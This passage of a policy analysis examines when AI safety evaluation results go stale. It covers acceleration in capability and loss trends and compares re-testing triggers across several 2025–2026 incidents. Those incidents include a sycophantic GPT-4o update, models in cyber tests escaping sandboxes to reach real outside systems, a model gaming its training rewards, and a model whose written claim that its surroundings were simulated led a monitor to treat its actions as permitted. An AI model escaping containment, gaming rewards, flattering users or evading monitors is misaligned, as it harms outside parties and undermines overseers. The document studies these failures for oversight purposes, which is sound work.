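That justifies an early test but not much more. Ho and colleagues describe their method as fairly ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which has a known false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold would take longer to reach.

### The time left to act

A 10-point margin lasts 8.6 months if capability rises 14 points a year and 4.3 months if it rises 28. If the pace doubles from 14 to 28 the day after the test and the alarm comes three months later, the developer has about 1.3 months left before the result expires. A new test that takes a month would finish about nine days before then. To finish in time, the developer needs a margin of at least 9.3 points, because capability rises that much in four months at the faster pace.

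An acceleration that starts later leaves less time to detect it, because progress at the old pace has already used part of the margin. If the pace doubles b months after the test, the result expires at 4.3 + b/2 months and the alarm comes at b + 3 months. If it doubles after three months, the result expires at 5.8 months, before the alarm at 6.

A cautious expiry date makes up for most of this weakness. Using the earlier forecast, the developer would re-test at 5.5 months anyway. The result can expire sooner only if the pace of progress doubles within about 2.4 months of the first test, and in all those cases the alarm sounds before the result expires. But the warning time shrinks from 1.3 months to about two days, which is too short to run a test. The developer would have to restrict the model as soon as the alarm sounded, despite the high chance of a false alarm.

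### Breaks in the real data

Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on 1,324 real scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It detected an acceleration in April 2024, when frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, so an alarm set to go off only when the rate doubled would have missed it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October.

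Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 by testing forecasts, which is closer to what setting an expiry date requires. It fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results. It then added one observation and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts of ECI scores, time horizons and a mathematics index, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

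The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

For Anthropic, METR could use the company's internal results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. Using AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, they estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer,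 the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

OpenAI's data concern a different quantity, pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this kind of prediction is the source of the intelligence that later training puts to use, and proposes it as a shared measure of progress.

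Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on the same held-out set of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

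*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill, found the most recent break in the trend. In the test, 20 models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result, so a model that takes 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

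In the same runs, the quality of the final result doubled relative to the expert every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn's method of calculating the multiplier may explain part of the difference. Any run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task, which could hide early progress and exaggerate the later rise. They reduce this problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 instead of directly with the expert.

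| Measure | Date of break | Change in pace | Time from break to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best capability scores, all developers (Ho and colleagues) | April 2024 | 1.95 times | 20 months |
| Anthropic's internal index (METR) | October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 13 months |
| TasteVal compute multiplier (Jaffe and Sherburn) | December 2025 | 4.7 times (roughly 2.8 to 8.2) | At least 9 months |
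| TasteVal final result (Jaffe and Sherburn) | None found | None | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | February 2026 | 7.1 times (4 to 10, depending on the fit) | 9 months |

The changes in pace can't be compared across rows, since the measures have different units and the ranges mean different things. The last column, which matters more for expiry dates, shows that in each case the public learned of the break long after a 10-point margin would have run out at double the pace. These gaps measure the delay for anyone who relied on published analyses, not how fast detection could be, since people inside the companies had the data sooner and nobody was running a continuous public monitor in 2024.

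### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Pretraining loss barely moved during the acceleration of 2024, then fell sharply in 2026, when the capability indices showed no break in trend. The 2024 mismatch is fairly simple to explain because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after it.

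Tracking loss alone can miss large capability gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress. A developer who tracked only loss would have seen almost none of it and would have had no warning when the gain exceeded a 10-point margin.

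The second mismatch is harder to explain. If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in measures of capability. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they spend reasoning before they answer. According to Techkoll, the researchers argue that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from better prediction and how much from better use of output tokens, and both ECI and METR's capability index let models use output tokens flexibly.

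As an invented example of how this could hide a break, suppose that better prediction added 1 point a year to the index before 2026 and better use of output added 13, for a total of 14. If the first figure then rose to 7 while the second fell to 7, the total would still be 14, and the index would follow a straight line even though one source of progress had become seven times as fast. The weakness of this explanation is that the second source has to slow down at about the time the first speeds up, and by about the same amount. METR called the idea a possible explanation and published it as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

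If the explanation is right, the steady index is only limited reassurance, because reinforcement learning could speed up again on top of the better base models, and capability scores would then rise faster than before. In that case, the loss curve would have shown the change before the benchmarks did.

Measurement problems could also explain part of the break in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published curve may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some early progress and made the old trend look flatter. OpenAI also admits that its held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility.

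According to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### What made progress faster

The recent breaks may mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The TasteVal results fit this explanation, since they suggest that models have recently become much more efficient at choosing experiments. But METR thinks other factors influenced the first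 part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, offers a simpler account. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced large-scale reasoning training first and then dominated the list of best scores. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they show one of similar size in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time, so the second may simply be the same change in training reaching Anthropic later.

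This account fits METR's lower estimate for all developers together, since one company catching up would raise its own scores more than those of the whole field. METR has seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist has not, but even the people closest to the data disagree. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

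Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have been a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, which was only 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argued against a jump alone, but not necessarily against a jump combined with a faster pace. dprkay also considers noise and hiring as explanations. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

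Whether an index shows faster progress can also depend on which benchmarks it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, whereas Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

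The table applies each estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to an old pace of 14 ECI points a year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Life of a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| METR, with all developers included | 1.4 times | 6.1 months |
| dprkay, jump and new slope | 1.63 times | 5.3 months, less whatever the jump uses up |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 times | 4.5 months |
| METR, top of the 95% interval | 2.8 times | 3.1 months |

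All of these are well below 8.6 months, so even a developer who finds every explanation plausible has good reason to shorten its expiry dates now.

The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve could instead be a backlog of ordinary improvements arriving together, followed by larger training runs that OpenAI already had the computing power for. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points to public reports that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

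By a rough calculation, a backlog of improvements that had not yet reached finished models could explain much of the apparent acceleration. Loss fell by 0.044 over two years at the old rate, then by 0.117 over nine months at the new rate. Averaged over the whole period, it fell by about 0.06 a year, which is still 2.7 times the old recorded rate, but much less than seven times. A backlog is a less convincing explanation for the apparent acceleration at Anthropic, whose loss had not stalled.

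The cause of the speed-up affects the next forecast, though not how quickly today's margin runs out. If reasoning training caused it, the pace should settle at its new level once every developer has adopted the method. If the cause was a backlog, progress would slow when the backlog eventually ran out. If better models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the pace should keep rising, and an expiry date based on this year's slope will be too late. Another year of data should help distinguish these explanations, but by then any result with a 10-point margin will have expired.

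### Anthropic's double-rate threshold

Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress is in effect a test for a break in the trend, with the added condition that AI-driven research plausibly caused the doubling. Applying it requires a baseline for the old pace, an estimate of the new one and a judgement about what caused the difference. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces the index used to estimate the pace to Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fits a line with two segments to its internal scores and compares their slopes.

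METR's baseline starts in March 2024. An earlier start would make the industry's current pace look more extreme, because the baseline would include more of the slow months before progress sped up in April 2024. The start date matters less for Anthropic if nostalgebraist is right that the company did not speed up that year. In either case the baseline has to stay fixed, because one that kept moving forward would gradually include the acceleration it is meant to help detect.

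Read strictly, the condition about cause requires AI's contribution alone to double the pace of progress. If the pace were 1.9 times its old level and AI had caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its old level to meet the condition. The word "plausibly" allows a looser reading, in which Anthropic need only show that AI might have caused the whole increase.

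Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how an estimate close to such a threshold can leave it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

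Available data can't distinguish a 1.97-fold increase in pace from a doubling. METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so there is close to an even chance that Anthropic's true pace has more than doubled. Because the usual first response is only more testing and closer monitoring, I think a developer should act well before it has proof.

The delay is also long. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, and Anthropic's public position ten months later was that research had not yet sped up twofold. At 1.9 times the old pace, capability rises about 22 ECI points in ten months, more than twice the margin in the example. The threshold may still serve its main purpose of prompting stronger precautions around automated research, but it is too slow for a developer to use in judging when its other safety results have expired.

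### The earliest useful warning

Loss can be the first sign of faster progress, because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins and long before release. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also has no obvious limit near the level of current models, so it can reveal an acceleration that a saturated benchmark could hide.

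But a change in loss is hard to turn into an expiry date. No one has shown how many ECI points a 0.1 fall in loss corresponds to, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests that the ratio is not fixed. A capability index that the developer runs on unreleased models is more useful, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning and uses the same units as the safety margin. Developers would probably do best to run extra capability tests on the model still in training when they see a break in loss, and to set the new expiry date from those tests.

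Requiring both indicators to agree before acting would be a mistake, because a developer following that rule would have missed both real accelerations. The 2024 acceleration appeared in capability scores but not in loss, and OpenAI's 2026 acceleration appeared in loss but not in the indices. Acting on either indicator would, however, produce more false alarms. If each gave a false alarm 38% of the time, independently of the other, the false-alarm rate would be 62% when acting on either and 14% when waiting for both.

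Outsiders are in a worse position because they depend on what companies publish. OpenAI released its loss data nine months after the break, and Anthropic released its curve in December only in response. Regulators or auditors who wanted to use loss as a warning would need the figures during each training run, measured on a fixed data set with a consistent way of splitting text into tokens. Each company could use a different data set, because its pace can be compared with its own past.

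### General capability and specific dangers

A break in a general index doesn't show that any particular dangerous capability is improving faster. Epoch AI found acceleration on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The two TasteVal measures give conflicting results even within one set of research tasks. A model's ability to help someone grow a pathogen depends on knowledge that is much harder to check automatically, so it could lag behind the index. It could instead jump when a new model combines several abilities that were each of little use alone.

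When general AI progress speeds up, a developer should therefore rerun its dangerous-capability tests early, although the speedup doesn't prove that the old results are wrong. It makes sense to start with cyber and automated research, which are closest to the skills that have accelerated, and then retest wherever the margins are smallest. Results about deception or filters don't have a margin that faster progress could use up, but each new model still needs its own tests.

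The absence of a break in a general capability index is even weaker evidence that progress in a specific domain has not sped up. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks in early 2026, METR saw no break in ECI, a general index. A developer who had used ECI to set the expiry date for its cyber results would have had no reason to change that date.

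## Whether re-testing triggers would have worked in known cases

In two of four public cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer tested the new model at the right time, but the tests missed the behaviour that later caused trouble.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

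The update did trigger re-testing, since OpenAI tests every update of this kind before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users liked the model. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive trial.

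That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. One change in the update was to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its trials, so a model that has learned to please users will do well in them. Testing each change separately would not have helped either, because each had looked beneficial alone and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the problem.

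Re-testing on a fixed date would not have helped unless someone had also added a sycophancy test. Monitoring worked about three days after the rollout began, because the fault was common and users complained publicly.

OpenAI also noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That change alone could have made an old finding that a slightly flattering model was harmless outdated, without any model update to trigger a new test.

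### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The jump was clear in exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack) but less clear in finding new flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search.

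The change trigger worked well here. Anthropic tested the new model and restricted it before any general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found greater capability, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

A schedule based only on dates would have been too late. Suppose a developer had assessed the cyber risk from all its models in early February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On a six-month schedule, the next assessment would have come in early August, four months after the announcement. On a three-month schedule, it would have come one month after.

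A forecast would have done little better. If the February model was on trend, the seven-month jump came on top of the two months that had passed, so the best model made nine months of ordinary progress in two. Any conclusion with a margin of less than nine months would have failed by 7 April. With the same uncertainties as the earlier forecast, the cautious expiry date for a nine-month margin is the end of July, 5.8 months after the test. Nine months may be too high, because *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in its own right. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the figure would be five months instead of nine.

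The choice of tests mattered as much as the timing. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated and hid much of the gap between the two models, which newer, harder benchmarks revealed. Some early comparisons also used a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) that was only about as capable as GPT-5.5. That model was about three months ahead of trend, so two snapshots called Mythos Preview differed by roughly four months of progress. A developer that tests a checkpoint therefore needs to test again before release.

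A trigger tied to release also misses the period when only staff can use a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos Preview was already in reinforcement learning in February. In early April, the company began an all-out effort to harden its security, partly because the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Testing the unfinished model earlier might have started that work sooner, but the weaker checkpoint shows that such a test could also have given false reassurance.

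### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sealed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three of the four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The earliest of these three dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

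It took about three months to find the first of these incidents, and the trigger was another company's disclosure. The fourth, from January, was found after about seven months, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR to review.

All the models involved were undergoing Anthropic's regular pre-release tests, so change triggers had worked in the narrow sense that testing took place. However, Anthropic concedes that nothing in its alignment audits had indicated misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

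Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra training environments meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was the one early sign, but the difference was within the variation between runs that the company had seen before. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the environments was a mistake.

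Anthropic later built a test that simulated the conditions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was provoking the models, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is much larger than the "small regression" in the original tests. But the new tests don't rank the models consistently. In a scenario about leaving a restricted environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

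Monitoring would have caught some of the actions in these incidents. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations. When it later ran an existing monitor on the incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. When that written reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions.

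### Whether an incident should suspend earlier results

An incident can weaken the evaluation results of models that were not involved in it. Suppose a fifth of new models have a serious fault, and a developer believes its audit catches nine in ten of the faulty ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of having the fault. If an incident reveals that the audit catches only three in ten, that chance rises to about 15% for every model that passed the same audit.

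That is a good reason to suspend some alignment results, but not all. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack, and it found in testing that the cyber filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Results about how an agent behaves on long, difficult tasks with network access lose most of their value, but results about honesty in everyday conversation lose little. Capability results can stand, since behaving badly doesn't make a model less capable.

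A suspension should end with a test that reproduces the conditions of the incident, because the first explanation may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was encouraged that its latest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. When researchers replayed the moment when the latest model had stopped, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. In the terms used here, the July conclusion was invalid from the start rather than stale.

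### AISI's pause

AISI had its own incident in the same week. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise across seven models, in which agents had internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 runs (nine of Mythos 5's 43 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35), agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

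One cause was an outdated judgement about the safety of the tests themselves. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A rule to review the decision with each new generation would have addressed this. A rule to review it after any serious incident elsewhere might also have worked, because OpenAI's disclosure came four days before the activity started. However, AISI might still have judged its own case to be different, because it had allowed internet access deliberately, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out.

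AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most activity around 1 October, after adding tighter network controls, real-time monitoring and changes to how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That announcement came about nine weeks after the incident. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the length of tasks models could complete would have grown by about 37% in that time, or 0.45 of a doubling. A conclusion with a margin of two doublings would have lost nearly a quarter of that margin while AISI could not run its riskiest tests.

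At about the same time, Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported on 11 August that OpenAI had paused some development of its Astra model and tightened restrictions on testing it. These precautions were reasonable, but they had a shared cause, so testing slowed in several places just when the incidents had cast doubt on existing results.

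The pause does not explain every gap in testing. AISI published its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, as the pause was ending. It did not get early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since beaten Zero Energy, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. AISI might have learned this earlier without the pause, but only if the range had been ready.

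### How the triggers compare

The table shows how each approach performed, or probably would have. Entries marked "inferred" are judgements about what would have happened, and the rest follow the organisations' own accounts.

| Approach | GPT-4o update | Mythos Preview jump | Incidents during tests | AISI's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change trigger | Led to tests that missed the fault | Led to tests and restricted access before general release | Led to audits that gave no warning | Inferred: new models would have called for tests that AISI could not run |
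| Six-month date | Inferred: no help without a new kind of test | Inferred: about four months late | Inferred: would have repeated the same audits | Inferred: any test due during the pause would have been late |
| Trend forecast | Inferred: no trend to forecast | Inferred: nearly four months late for a nine-month margin | Inferred: no trend to forecast | Inferred: could have estimated the lost margin |
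| Monitoring | Found the fault in about three days | Inferred: no help before release | Found AISI's incident in about three days, but missed Anthropic's for months | Inferred: could not replace capability tests |
| Incident trigger | User complaints contributed to the rollback | No incident to act on | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its own cases in three days | Started the pause |

Of the triggers compared, change triggers were the best at prompting a test, but they did little to ensure that it was the right test, and testing more often would not have fixed that. Incident triggers led people to look for behaviour they had not thought to test, but only after something had gone wrong.

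In several cases, people had some evidence of a problem but discounted it. OpenAI's experts had doubts about GPT-4o, and Anthropic saw a small regression in Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Adding triggers will not help much if the people who receive the warnings have strong commercial reasons to dismiss them.

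### What the known cases leave out

Public cases make detection look better than it is, because a failure becomes public only if somebody notices it. Suppose 20 results go stale in a year, four of them cause visible trouble within a week, and nobody ever discovers the other 16. Someone who looked only at the known cases would conclude that people find every failure within a week, when they find only one in five. The January incident nearly stayed hidden too, since the original tests, the routine reviews and Anthropic's first search all missed it.

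The bias also works in the other direction, because successful triggers are rarely publicized. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards, so it discarded three days of training and fixed the environments responsible. It described this publicly only in August, in a post prompted by the later incidents. The four cases therefore can't provide a success rate for any kind of trigger.

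### A cheap test that leads to a full one

The short screening tests proposed earlier for changed models could also run on a fixed schedule, with a full evaluation only after an alarm. In the earlier example, a full evaluation costs $1 million, the hazard is 0.5 a year, and losses run at $16 million a year while people rely on a stale result. If a monthly screen costs $20,000, gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches 80% of stale results, its benefit depends on why it misses the other 20%.

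| Yearly cost | Full test every six months | Monthly screen that misses by chance | Monthly screen blind to a fifth of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Full tests after alarms | None | $1.1 million | $1.0 million |
| Scheduled full tests | $2.0 million | None | $0.9 million |
| Losses from stale results | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
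| Total | $4.0 million | $1.8 million | $3.3 million |

The screen cuts the total cost by more than half if it misses failures only by chance, because next month's run will probably catch them. But if it cannot detect some kinds of failure at all, as with the GPT-4o and Mythos 5 failures, the developer still needs a scheduled full evaluation about every 13 months, and most of the saving disappears. The full evaluation must also include tests that the screen lacks, or it will miss the same failures.

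Screens should therefore cover many behaviours, even if they measure each one roughly. AISI's optstop tool would help spread a small budget over many behaviours, because it keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise. Human judgement can also count as an alarm. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when its measurements look good, a rule that could have stopped the April update. A small regression like the one in Mythos 5 should lead to more testing before release, and someone who is not responsible for the product's usability should make the decision.

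### What happens when a re-test is late

If no rule says what happens when a re-test is late, the old result stays in force. A safer rule would bar the developer from giving the system new tools, permissions or groups of users from the day the re-test is due until it is complete. If the delay continued, the developer would return to the last configuration with a valid result. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version ready to serve. For a new model with no tested predecessor, the developer would instead limit access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

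When a test is overdue, the default has to be restricting the system rather than rushing the testers. AISI needed about nine weeks to make its riskiest tests safer, and a deadline that forced it to resume after four weeks could have caused another incident. Restrictions also burden users, so they should be proportionate to how much the missing test matters. An overdue test of an agent's behaviour on open networks is a good reason to withhold network access, but not to withdraw a writing assistant.

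### Who can call for a re-test

A developer may miss problems in its own testing, which is another reason to let someone outside the company require a re-test. In Anthropic's case, preparing transcripts for METR's review exposed the missing set before the review began. But the review depended on an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign, which initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

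Government testers are poorly placed to fill this role. The US framework for testing models' hacking ability is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, August 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the government's small testing division has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. AISI's experience in September suggests that one government's request can be enough to keep a model from another government's testers.

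An outside body would need access to the current configuration and the power to require a test on stated grounds, such as an overdue re-test, a credible new attack or a serious incident at any developer. Incidents at other developers matter because both Anthropic's search and the missed opportunity at AISI began with OpenAI's disclosure. More than one body should hold this power, so that a pause at one doesn't stop re-testing everywhere.
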